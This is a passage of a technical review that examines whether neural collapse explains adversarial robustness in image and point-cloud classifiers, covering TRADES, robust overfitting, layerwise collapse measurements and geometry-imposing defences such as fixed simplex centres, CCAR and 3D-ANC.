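The TRADES loss does not rule out collapse. In the unconstrained features model, the optimiser can place features freely. Extended to TRADES, the model gives each image one vector for its clean version and another for its perturbed version, with weight decay on only the last layer and the clean vectors. The optimiser can then make the second term of the loss zero by setting each perturbed vector equal to its clean partner, without changing the first term. This leaves ordinary cross-entropy with weight decay, and Zhu and colleagues proved that its only global minimisers are simplexes. The model therefore predicts that clean features collapse under TRADES, but they did not. The difference must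 come from something the model leaves out, such as the limits on how a real feature map can move the two vectors, or the path that training takes.

One possible cause is the target that each method uses for a perturbed image. Adversarial training uses the label, which is the same for every image of a class, while TRADES uses the network's prediction for the clean image, which can vary within a class. Suppose the network gives one cat image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for frog, and gives another cat image 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Adversarial training pulls the perturbed versions of both images towards 100% cat. TRADES pulls them towards each image's own clean prediction, in which dog is more likely than frog for the first cat and less likely for the second. In a collapsed network, all cats have the same prediction, with equal probabilities for the wrong classes, so the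 second term of TRADES preserves differences that collapse would remove. The first term still pulls both clean images towards the label, so the second term can weaken the tendency to collapse but perhaps not eliminate it.

The second term also acts on the clean prediction. Let $p$ be the total probability that the network gives to wrong classes on a clean image and $q$ the same probability on the perturbed image. Late in training both are small. If the perturbation raises all the wrong probabilities by the same factor, the loss on the image is approximately

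$$p + \beta\left(q - p - p\log\frac{q}{p}\right).$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1-\beta\log(q/p)$, which is negative whenever $q/p > e^{1/\beta}$. For the usual $\beta = 6$, this threshold is 1.18, so if the perturbation raises the probability of a mistake by more than 18%, the loss falls when the network becomes *less* confident on the clean image. TRADES therefore restrains the growth of the clean margin until the perturbed margin is nearly as large. In standard training, greater confidence always lowers the loss on a correctly classified image, which drives the margin growth behind collapse.

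An experimenter could test these ideas fairly easily by replacing the clean prediction in the second term with the true label, or by keeping the second term from changing the clean prediction, and seeing whether collapse returns. Varying $\beta$ would also help. At $\beta = 0$ TRADES is standard training, which does collapse, so the measures must start to rise somewhere between 0 and 6.

Existing theory only partly explains collapse under adversarial training. Su and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2020) and Lv and Zhu (2022), who studied where such training converges. In restricted settings, such as linearly separable data or networks whose outputs scale in a simple way with their weights, it tends towards a solution that separates the perturbed examples by the largest possible margin. This is consistent with a simplex on perturbed images, because the simplex is the largest-margin arrangement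 when the features can be chosen freely, but the inference has not been proved for real networks. Su and colleagues called for a theory that goes beyond the unconstrained features model. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published one for adversarial training or repeated their measurements.

### Perturbed test images

All the evidence for a stable simplex comes from training images. On test images, Su and colleagues found less collapse after robust training than after standard training. The perturbed test features did not form a simplex with either method, and accuracy on perturbed test images was below 40%.

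They attribute the missing simplex to this low accuracy, and it is enough to explain the NC1 values. The formula used earlier for partly successful attacks gives a trace of 72 at 40% accuracy with evenly spread mistakes, even if every feature lies exactly on a vertex. Uneven mistakes can also distort the angles between class means, as they probably did in the networks with standard training. Grouping the test features by predicted label would show whether they still gather near the vertices.

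Robust accuracy and collapse do not increase together on test images either. In the last stage of adversarial training, Su and colleagues saw accuracy on perturbed test images rise somewhat while the NC2 measure also rose, indicating that the class means were moving away from a simplex. This is only one observation, and their measure of unequal lengths can grow simply because all features grow. Still, if a better simplex made a network more robust, one would expect the NC2 measure to fall as accuracy rose.

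### Robust overfitting

The gap between 100% accuracy on perturbed training images and less than 40% on perturbed test images is an extreme case of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues used this term for adversarial training that, after a certain point, keeps improving robustness on the training set but reduces it on the test set. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and ended at 48.6%. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. The final values for adversarial training are averages over the last five epochs.

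| Dataset and training method | Radius | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 55.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
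| ImageNet, adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In standard training, by contrast, networks can usually keep fitting their training data without much harm to test accuracy, and Papyan and colleagues listed better generalisation as a benefit of the terminal phase. Rice and colleagues could not find a comparable regime for robust accuracy. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the robust accuracy curve smoother, but it peaked lower and showed the same decline. Wider networks had higher robust test accuracy, but their final accuracy was still below their best.

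The most effective simple remedy was early stopping, which uses the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published result had also come from an early checkpoint. A pre-activation ResNet18 reached 53.1% robust test accuracy with early stopping, but only 44.8% when trained to the end with the best setting of weight decay, even though weight decay promotes collapse.

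Su and colleagues used the same architecture, took their adversarial training code from Rice and colleagues, and cut the learning rate at the same epochs. They trained for longer so that collapse could develop, and they report significant robust overfitting with both training methods. The simplex on perturbed training images therefore became sharper after robust test accuracy had fallen from its peak. Someone who wanted the most robust network would have stopped training much earlier, before the simplex was complete.

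Su and colleagues' description of the simplex of an adversarially trained network as "resilient" therefore applies to the images and the kind of attack used in training. For most test images, the same attack still moves the feature into another class's region. A network can apparently learn to keep its features stable around 50,000 training images without learning to do so around others, much as the feature map built from distances to training images was perfectly robust near those images and useless elsewhere.

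Collapse is probably not the cause of robust overfitting. TRADES networks do not collapse, yet they overfit almost as badly as networks that do. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at the larger perturbation radii used in training and much milder at 2/255. Su and colleagues found that the larger radii also gave the most stable simplex on training images, so a comparison across radii could easily make collapse seem to cause overfitting when the radius is responsible for both.

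*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the most robust checkpoint with the final one to see which test images lose their robustness. A substantial share of the images that withstood attacks at the first checkpoint no longer did at the final one, although the network still classified the clean versions correctly. The paper concludes that overfitting leaves the clean features intact but shrinks the margin around them, probably because the network memorises noise in the training images that an attacker can exploit. In the terms used here, the clean test features stay in their class's region while input sensitivity near them grows, a change that collapse measures on clean images would hardly detect.

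### Where robust accuracy stands

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above these figures, mainly through much more training data. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for the radius of 8/255 was a model from 2024 with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this ranking in July, none published after 2024. A better network may exist outside the leaderboard.

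| Entry on RobustBench | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues (radius slightly below 8/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Highest entry with no extra or synthetic images listed | 86.10% | 58.09% |
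| Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bunzel gives a higher maximum of 75.28%, the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse. MeanSparse modifies the leading network by suppressing small deviations of its internal activations from their average. The gradients of this added operation are hard to use directly, and a version of PGD adapted to it fools the network on more images than AutoAttack does. RobustBench therefore lowers the figure to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse in second place.

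Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Across the 98 models, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below that of standard training with the same or a closely related architecture.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the leading network, a very large ResNet variant, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it with the TRADES loss at $\beta = 5$ on 500 million examples, most of them drawn from 300 million synthetic images made by generative models. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%.

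They do not report collapse measures, so we can only infer whether this network has collapsed. Two features of the training recipe make collapse unlikely. It uses the loss under which Su and colleagues found no collapse, and the network sees each synthetic image only once or twice, whereas the terminal phase requires training on the same images long after the network has fitted them. The network sees the original CIFAR-10 images far more often. They make up one in eight training examples, so each of the 50,000 images appears about 1,250 times. The network could therefore have fitted them very closely, and it would be worth measuring collapse separately on the original and synthetic images.

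Cleaner evidence comes from another of their networks, which trained only on synthetic images and saw nearly every one just once, yet reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. When each image is new, there is no fixed training set on which the error can reach zero and the loss can then keep shrinking for hundreds of epochs. A network can evidently come within about two points of the record without a terminal phase in the usual sense.

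More data and computing power alone may not take robust accuracy to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of data, and found that it levels off at about 90%. To see why, they showed people the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. With these excluded, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. The study had only four participants, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4.

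On about 39% of the 727 images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. These deceptive images number roughly 280, or 3% of the test set. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that people also see a deer, the feature should move to the deer mean. Even an ideal classifier would therefore not keep every perturbed test feature at the vertex of its original label, so some of the missing collapse on perturbed test images may come from the labels rather than from a weakness in the network.

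## Collapse and attacks layer by layer

Every collapse measurement so far used the features just before the final linear layer. An attack that moves such a feature to another vertex changes each pixel value by only a few steps, so the small change must grow into a large one somewhere inside the network. Measuring collapse at inner layers, on both clean and attacked images, helps show where that growth occurs.

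### Measuring collapse at inner layers

The definitions extend to layer $l$ if we compute the class means, the covariances and the nearest-class-mean rule from that layer's output $h_l(x)$ instead of the feature $h(x)$. The only exception is NC3, because an inner layer has no classifier weights to compare with the class means. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) computes the same layerwise covariances for a ResNet18 on corrupted versions of the CIFAR images, so the method also works on images outside the training set.

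On clean training images, within-class spread declines with remarkable regularity from layer to layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured it with the trace $D = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$, the same quantity that Su and colleagues use for NC1. (Weijie Su, who wrote this paper with He, is not the Su who led the attack experiments.) If $D_0$ is the value for the raw images and $D_l$ the value after $l$ layers, they found that

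$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

for some ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the trace halved about every three and a half layers. After 19 layers, about 2% of it remains.

In the nine networks of He and Su's main illustration, the correlation between layer number and $\log D_l$ was at least 0.997 in absolute value. These were simple fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. For each optimizer, He and Su reported the learning rate whose results fitted the law best, so selection explains some of the precision. The law did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training. It was less clear in ResNet18 and did not seem to hold in BERT. In the 20-layer network, the law appeared before collapse was complete. The regular decline was visible at epoch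 100, but the last layer's trace did not settle until after epoch 400.

He and Su argue that the law makes a network more robust to changes in its weights, because reducing the trace by the same ratio at every layer minimises the effect of errors in those ratios. Suppose two layers together reduce the trace to a quarter. If each halves it and an error adds 0.01 to both ratios, the total becomes $0.51^2 = 0.260$. If the ratios are 0.9 and 0.278 instead, the same errors give 0.262, a slightly larger change. The argument does not involve perturbed images.

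### A model with features tied to an earlier layer

The unconstrained features model cannot explain a gradual decline, because its optimiser may place every feature exactly at its class mean. Extending the model to several layers does not help, since it then predicts exact collapse in all of them. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, therefore added a penalty that keeps the features $H$ near a fixed matrix $H_0$, which represents the output of an earlier layer:

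$$\min_{W,H}\;\frac{1}{2Cn}\|WH-Y\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2C}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2Cn}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\gamma}{2Cn}\|H-H_0\|_F^2 .$$

$Y$ holds the correct labels, $n$ is the number of examples per class, and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ act as weight decay. A large $\gamma$ means little processing happens between the two layers. The solution is then close to a single small gradient descent step from $H_0$ on the remaining terms, with $W$ always optimal for the current features. Tirer and colleagues proved that the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ strictly decreases along the continuous version of this descent until it reaches zero. For large enough $\gamma$, the later layer's features are therefore more collapsed than the earlier layer's.

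The result applies to one new layer added on top of fixed features, whereas ordinary training adjusts all layers together. To match the theory, the researchers trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one hidden layer at a time, up to ten layers, and froze each layer before adding the next. Within-class spread fell as they added layers.

Another of their theorems shows that if $H_0$ has nearly collapsed, a deviation from collapse in one class reaches the same class in $H$ multiplied by factors between $1-\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}/\gamma$ and 1. No deviation grows, but this does not guarantee robustness to attacks. The theorem compares two solutions of the training problem, one for each version of $H_0$, so the optimiser can readjust $W$ and $H$ after the deviation. An attacker perturbs an image after training, when the weights are fixed. Like the unconstrained model, this model cannot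 represent perturbed images.

### Attacked examples at each depth

Su and colleagues measured collapse after the first convolution and each of the four residual blocks of their ResNet18, and after each of the eight convolutional blocks of their VGG11. On clean images, within-class spread fell progressively with depth after both standard and adversarial training, but more slowly after adversarial training. A possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that a robust network's layers must not magnify small changes, so they have less freedom to pull apart similar-looking images of different classes.

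In networks with standard training, the features of attacked images were as collapsed as those of clean images in the early layers. The degree of collapse differed only in later layers, and by the last layer the attacked features no longer collapsed. Su and colleagues infer that the early layers do not distinguish clean from attacked data and "maintain reliable simplices on perturbed data".

The measures support a weaker conclusion. Early layers have collapsed least, even on clean images, and extra scatter barely changes a trace that is already large. Suppose a ten-class simplex has class means of length 1, and an attack shifts each feature by 0.2 in a random direction within the span of the means. If features typically lie 2 from their class mean, the trace rises by 1%, from 36 to 36.36. If they typically lie 0.1 away, it rises fivefold, from 0.09 to 0.45. A shift of the same size relative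 to the class means would therefore be hard to detect from the trace in an early layer but easy to detect in a late one. Early features can also differ in ways that collapse measures do not capture. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) reports that attacked images produce early-layer outputs with different statistics from those of clean images.

Su and colleagues conclude that early layers are more robust to attack. At each layer, they assigned every attacked image to the nearest class mean of the clean training images. In early layers, this rule correctly classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in both the training and test sets, whereas the whole network misclassified every attacked training image.

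### What the 40% measures

The perturbations in that experiment maximised the loss of the whole network, not the loss of the early-layer classifier. The 40% therefore shows how poorly an attack on one classifier transfers to another. Measuring a classifier's robust accuracy requires attacking that classifier directly.

The two quantities can differ by the largest possible amount. Suppose the label appears in two pixels, each with the value 0.1 for class A and $-0.1$ for class B, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.15. One classifier uses only the left pixel and another uses only the right. An attack on the right-hand classifier changes only the right pixel, so it reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0% and leaves the left-hand one at 100%. A direct attack on the left-hand classifier also reduces its accuracy to 0%, and changing both pixels fools both classifiers at once.

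Interpreting the 40% also requires the early-layer rule's accuracy on clean images. If that accuracy is 45%, the transferred attack had almost no effect, but if it is 80%, the attack halved the rule's accuracy.

In adversarially trained networks, the early-layer classifiers did worse on attacked images, but Su and colleagues caution that the numbers are not directly comparable because each network faced perturbations computed against itself. Perturbations that raise a robust network's loss often change what the image appears to show, as the human study of the CIFAR-10 leader suggested, so they may well transfer better to other classifiers.

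A direct attack would be simple to run. The nearest-mean rule at layer $l$ picks the class with the largest value of

$$2\langle\mu_c,h_l(x)\rangle-\|\mu_c\|^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the uncentred mean at that layer. These scores are linear in the feature, like those of an ordinary last layer, so PGD and AutoAttack can use them without modification. To support the claim about early layers, accuracy would have to stay well above zero at 8/255, and ideally near 40%, on test images. The same test on an adversarially trained network would make the comparison fair.

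### Direct attacks on inner layers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on an early-layer nearest-class-mean classifier. The closest experiment is in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). They froze a 152-layer ResNet fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's output. When they attacked the final layer at 8/255, the probes lost little accuracy except in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only there. This agrees with the layerwise results of Su and colleagues.

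They then attacked the probes directly, at several depths from the first layer to the last. Each attack drove its target's accuracy to 0%, while probes at distant depths mostly kept theirs. The early layers were therefore as easy to fool as the late ones when attacked directly. A nearest-mean rule is also a linear classifier, but its weights come from averages instead of training, and it could in principle be harder to fool than a trained probe. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect the 40% to survive a direct attack.

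Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a defence to exploit the fact that attacks transfer poorly between depths. It combines the predictions of many layers, limits the influence of any single layer, and feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained a version with the published code and attacked it on 100 test images.

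| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Best combination of adaptive attacks | 10.9% |

The combination rule had hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks. Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation let perturbations exceed the agreed radius, and the table gives the corrected figures. Because the defence also randomises its input, the experiment does not isolate the inner layers. Still, it shows that one small perturbation can make a vote among many layers give the wrong answer, even when attacks on individual layers transfer poorly.

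*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) proposes another weighted vote, based on how similar an image's features are to the class centres at each layer of a ResNet-20. Evaluating that method would likewise require attacking all the votes together.

### How a small shift grows with depth

A perturbation shifts the output of layer $l$ by $\delta_l = h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)$. For a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the bound

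$$\|\delta_l\|_2\le\sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|\delta_{l-1}\|_2 ,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. The paper describes layers with a value above 1 as amplifying the shift, but the bound only permits amplification. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a largest singular value of 2. The product of the bounds is 4, yet the two layers together leave every shift unchanged. An attack has to find a direction that successive layers all stretch.

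*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound from a hidden layer to the output. A shift at layer $l$ changes the final scores by at most the shift's length times a constant for the remaining layers, and that constant is typically larger for earlier layers.

Modest amplification from block to block is enough to move a feature from one vertex to another. In a hypothetical network with eight blocks, the class means at every block form a ten-class simplex and are rescaled to length 1. An attack shifts the first block's feature by 0.05 from its own class mean towards another vertex. To cover the full distance of 1.49 by the last block, the shift must grow about 30 times over seven transitions. The table shows two ways this could happen.

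| Block | Shift if every transition multiplies it by 1.62 | Shift if only the last two do, by 5.46 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The nearest-mean rule fails once the shift exceeds 0.745. With equal gains, it classifies the attacked image correctly through block 6 and fails from block 7. With concentrated gains, it fails only at block 8. An early-layer classifier can therefore be right about an image that the whole network misclassifies, because the shift has not yet grown large enough to cause an error. Both columns have the same average input sensitivity from image to last block, just enough for a full leap. Real early features scatter widely, so some would cross a boundary much sooner.

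Measurements suggest that the effect of an attack grows unevenly across layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared clean images with attacked and harmlessly altered versions at every layer, and found that the attack's effect tended to grow sharply at a few transitions between layers. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) also measured amplification at each layer, which tended to rise with the attack's success. Neither result shows how much of the shift points towards another class mean, which the leaping calculation requires. A study could measure this by projecting each layer's shift onto the line between the two class means and dividing by the distance between them.

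An attack can grow in the same layers where collapse progresses. In He and Su's 20-layer network, the typical distance from a feature to its class mean, relative to the separation between classes, shrank by about 10% per layer ($\sqrt{0.818}\approx0.90$). That contraction applies to differences between training images of the same class. An attacker can choose a direction in which those images hardly differ, and standard training puts little pressure on the network to shrink perturbations in that direction.

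Siddiqui and Breuel tested whether robust late layers could solve this problem by not amplifying what the early layers pass on. They retrained selected parts of VGG and ResNet networks on clean or attacked images from CIFAR-10, Imagenette and ImageNet. Retraining the late layers was not enough for robustness, and they traced the vulnerability to the early layers that extract low-level features. This conclusion is compatible with the 40%, although it seems to contradict the claim that "early layers are more robust". An attack on the whole network can leave enough class information in the early features for a simple rule to use, while retrained late layers face new attacks that exploit those same features.

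## Defences that impose or use the class geometry

Siddiqui and Breuel could not make a network robust by retraining only its late layers. That is a bad sign for defences that act on the last features by fixing in advance where the classes lie or how tightly they cluster. Still, changing the geometry deliberately tests its causal role more directly than measuring ordinary training does. If the simplex made networks robust, imposing it should raise robust accuracy even under attacks designed for the defence. Standard training already produces a simplex on the training images, yet the network has no accuracy under PGD, so an imposed simplex would have to help in some other way, perhaps by reducing scatter on test images.

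### Fixed simplex centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used the simplex as a defence before neural collapse had a name. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, they fix one centre $\mu^\star_c$ per class at the vertices of a scaled simplex and train only the feature map, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\|h(x)-\mu^\star_y\|_2^2 .$$

The class centres are in the target arrangement from the start, so training only has to gather the features around them. The network assigns an image to the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy constrains relative scores and lets features spread out, whereas dense clusters give the network more examples in each region from which to learn stable behaviour.

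This loss can make a defence look strong only because the attack is weak. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the feature with respect to the image, the training loss gives an attacker the gradient $J^\top(h(x)-\mu^\star_y)$. This gradient vanishes when the feature is exactly at its centre, even if $J$ is large and the network is extremely sensitive. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the difference between the squared distances to two centres, whose gradient is proportional to $J^\top(\mu^\star_k-\mu^\star_y)$ wherever the feature lies. The choice of attack loss therefore matters more when the features are more fully collapsed.

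Pang and colleagues tested attacks adapted to their loss and reported better robustness against them. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented the method, along with twelve other defences.

A version that combines the fixed centres with adversarial training is much more robust. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 80.89%, and its published robust accuracy was 55.0%, which AutoAttack lowered to 43.48%. The network of Madry and colleagues, which uses adversarial training without fixed centres, scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard. The two networks differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the centres, but it doesn't suggest a large benefit.

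*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides a closer comparison. Its method rescales all features and weight vectors to length 1 and adds an angular margin during adversarial training. This imposes the equal lengths of the simplex but leaves the angles free. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 53.74%, against 53.42% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, which has the same architecture. Imposing part of the geometry may therefore improve adversarial training slightly, but a difference of 0.3 points between two training recipes is weak evidence.

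### Losses that compact the classes

Other methods learn the class centres during training. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) pulls each feature towards a learned centre for its class and pushes it away from the centres of other classes. The loss also pushes the centres apart and acts at several depths in the network. On CIFAR-10, the defence had a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a published robust accuracy of 32.32%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%.

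A weakness of the loss is that it rewards large distances between classes, and a network can increase every distance in feature space by scaling up all its features and centres. This scaling doesn't move any decision boundary in image space.

*CÆNL* penalises scatter in a way that rules out this shortcut. It first rescales every feature to length 1, then computes the average squared distance $W$ from features to their class means and the average squared distance $B$ from the class means to their overall mean. With $q = \log W - \log B$, the training loss is

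$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \sum_l \lambda_l\,H\big(q_l-q_l^\star\big) + \text{a penalty for too little separation},$$

where $l$ runs over two late stages of a ResNet. The target $q_l^\star$ corresponds to a ratio 10% below its starting value, and $H$ is zero below the target and grows above it. The strength $\lambda_l$ is either a constant or the output of a rule that raises it when scatter exceeds the target.

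The method is a form of active learning, in which a network repeatedly selects the images that people should label next. Its main experiments use 100 ImageNet classes and label 60% of the training images. The three conditions below all select the images with the least certain predictions. AutoAttack then tests each final network on 5,000 images for each of six random seeds. The scatter ratio is the geometric mean over the two stages.

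| Penalty on scatter | Scatter ratio $W/B$ | Clean accuracy | Images that survive AutoAttack, out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 | 71.46% | 3 |
| Constant strength of 0.03 | 2.73 | 72.26% | 0 |
| Strength set by feedback | 1.60 | 73.36% | 1 |

Average robust accuracy did not exceed 0.017% in any of the twelve conditions. Conditions with more compact classes had better accuracy on clean images but no detectable robustness at this radius.

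The experiment has two limitations. A ratio of 1.60 is far from collapse, so the experiment tests the effect of making classes more compact, not of full collapse. The radius of 8/255 is severe for images of this size (Rice and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet), and when every network's accuracy under attack is zero, small differences in robustness can't show up. Attacks at 1/255 or 2/255 would show whether the penalty moves the boundaries at all.

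### A simplex head for point clouds

The boldest recent claim comes from outside image recognition. A point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of points on its surface, and an attacker can shift, add or delete points. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, replace the last layer of point-cloud classifiers with a simplex. They train the feature $h$ of an object of class $k$ with

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{E_WE_H}}\left(w_k^\top h-\sqrt{E_WE_H}\right)^2 ,$$

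where $E_W$ and $E_H$ are upper limits on the squared lengths of the weight vector and the feature. Two additions deal with unequal class sizes and with similar-looking classes such as desks and tables. The simplex may rotate as a whole during training, and after ten epochs a second loss rewards a high cosine with the object's own class mean and a low cosine with the nearest wrong one.

On ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of object, the defence raised the DGCNN network's average accuracy under five attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%, and its clean accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9%. The best competing defence reached 46.9% under attack. For a second network, PointNet, replacing the head accounted for 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained.

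Four further attacks, which aim to preserve the object's shape, give more mixed results. The table shows DGCNN's accuracies. Outlier removal deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, and PointCutMix is a training method that mixes points from two objects.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal alone | PointCutMix | *3D-ANC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first five | 27.2% | 31.4% | 41.4% | 80.9% |
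| KNN | 12.5% | 17.5% | 38.3% | 80.4% |
| GeoA3 (800 objects) | 4.8% | 24.3% | 53.8% | 31.9% |
| SI | 2.5% | 6.2% | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| HiT | 70.1% | 73.8% | 65.6% | 78.5% |

An attacker can use whichever attack works on a given object, so an average over attacks overstates robustness. Based on the results for SI alone, accuracy against such an attacker is at most 28.4% for DGCNN, 53.0% for PointNet and 24.6% for PCT, a transformer. The bounds for DGCNN and PointNet are still higher than the worst result of any competing defence, but for PCT another defence has a worst result of 33.9%.

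Some of the robustness may also come from the outlier removal that Huang and colleagues apply before classification, rather than from the simplex. On PointNet, outlier removal alone raises accuracy under GeoA3 from 8.1% to 51.3%, and the full method reaches 55.3%. Their ablation does not separate the effect of the new head from that of outlier removal, and they do not report computing the attacks through the removal step.

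None of the nine attacks targets this defence specifically. Given the history of fixed centres, this is a serious gap, especially as the training loss again has zero gradient at a perfectly aligned feature. The theoretical analysis does not fill this gap, because it shows only that training pulls the features of training objects towards their weight vectors. Giving PointNet a new head raises its accuracy under one standard attack from 1.6% to 78.5%. This could be because point-cloud networks behave differently from image networks, or equally because the attack stopped working. A test with a suitable attack loss, computed through the outlier removal, could distinguish between these explanations.

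The adversarial training baseline is also weak. PointNet fine-tuned on examples from one attack was only 15.1% accurate under that attack, and its average accuracy over the first five attacks fell from 39.5% to 25.3%. The results therefore don't show that a simplex head can match competent adversarial training.

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96, across nine versions of PointNet, between average accuracy under attack and a measure of how compact and well separated the classes are. Five of the versions have accuracies between 25.3% and 45.4%, and the other four, which all have the simplex head, have accuracies between 71.2% and 78.8%. With two groups so far apart, almost any measure that differs between them will correlate strongly with accuracy, whether or not it causes the difference.

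### Blocks in place of a simplex

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reject the simplex because it spreads every class over all feature dimensions. They give each class its own block of coordinates instead. A ResNet18 with 512 feature values and 100 classes has five coordinates per class, with twelve left over that no class may use. If $\mathcal{O}_y$ is the set of coordinates outside the block of class $y$, the training loss is

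$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{O}_y|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{O}_y}h_j(x)^2 ,\qquad \lambda = 3 .$$

The contrast with the simplex is smaller than it looks. Features in separate blocks are perpendicular. Suppose the uncentred means $\mu_c$ all have length 1, and measure them from their overall average $\mu_G$. Then

$$\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rangle = -\frac1C,\qquad \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 = 1-\frac1C ,$$

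so the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. The centred means form an exact simplex. What the blocks really change is the scatter, since a class may vary freely within its own five coordinates.

The accompanying theorem guarantees a correct decision if a perturbation $\delta$ of the feature satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \min_{k\ne y}\frac{w_y^\top h}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2},$$

which is 0.707 when the feature and the weights have length 1. Samanta and colleagues call the result certified robustness, but like Papyan and colleagues' theorems it does not cover changes to the image.

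A further result shows that random noise in the feature rarely threatens any one class, because a block of five coordinates out of 512 receives only about a tenth of the noise's length. As with the simplex, an adversary who chooses the direction needs a much smaller perturbation, here about a tenth as long.

The experiments follow this division between random and chosen perturbations. On the hundred-class ImageNet subset, the method did better than cross-entropy under Gaussian noise and under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one full-size step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Under PGD with 20 steps, the two were comparable. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the geometry does not help against iterative attacks, although in their abstract they present adversarial robustness as emerging from a well-built feature space. They do not report results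 for AutoAttack or for an attack designed for the method, and such results could only weaken the case for robustness further.

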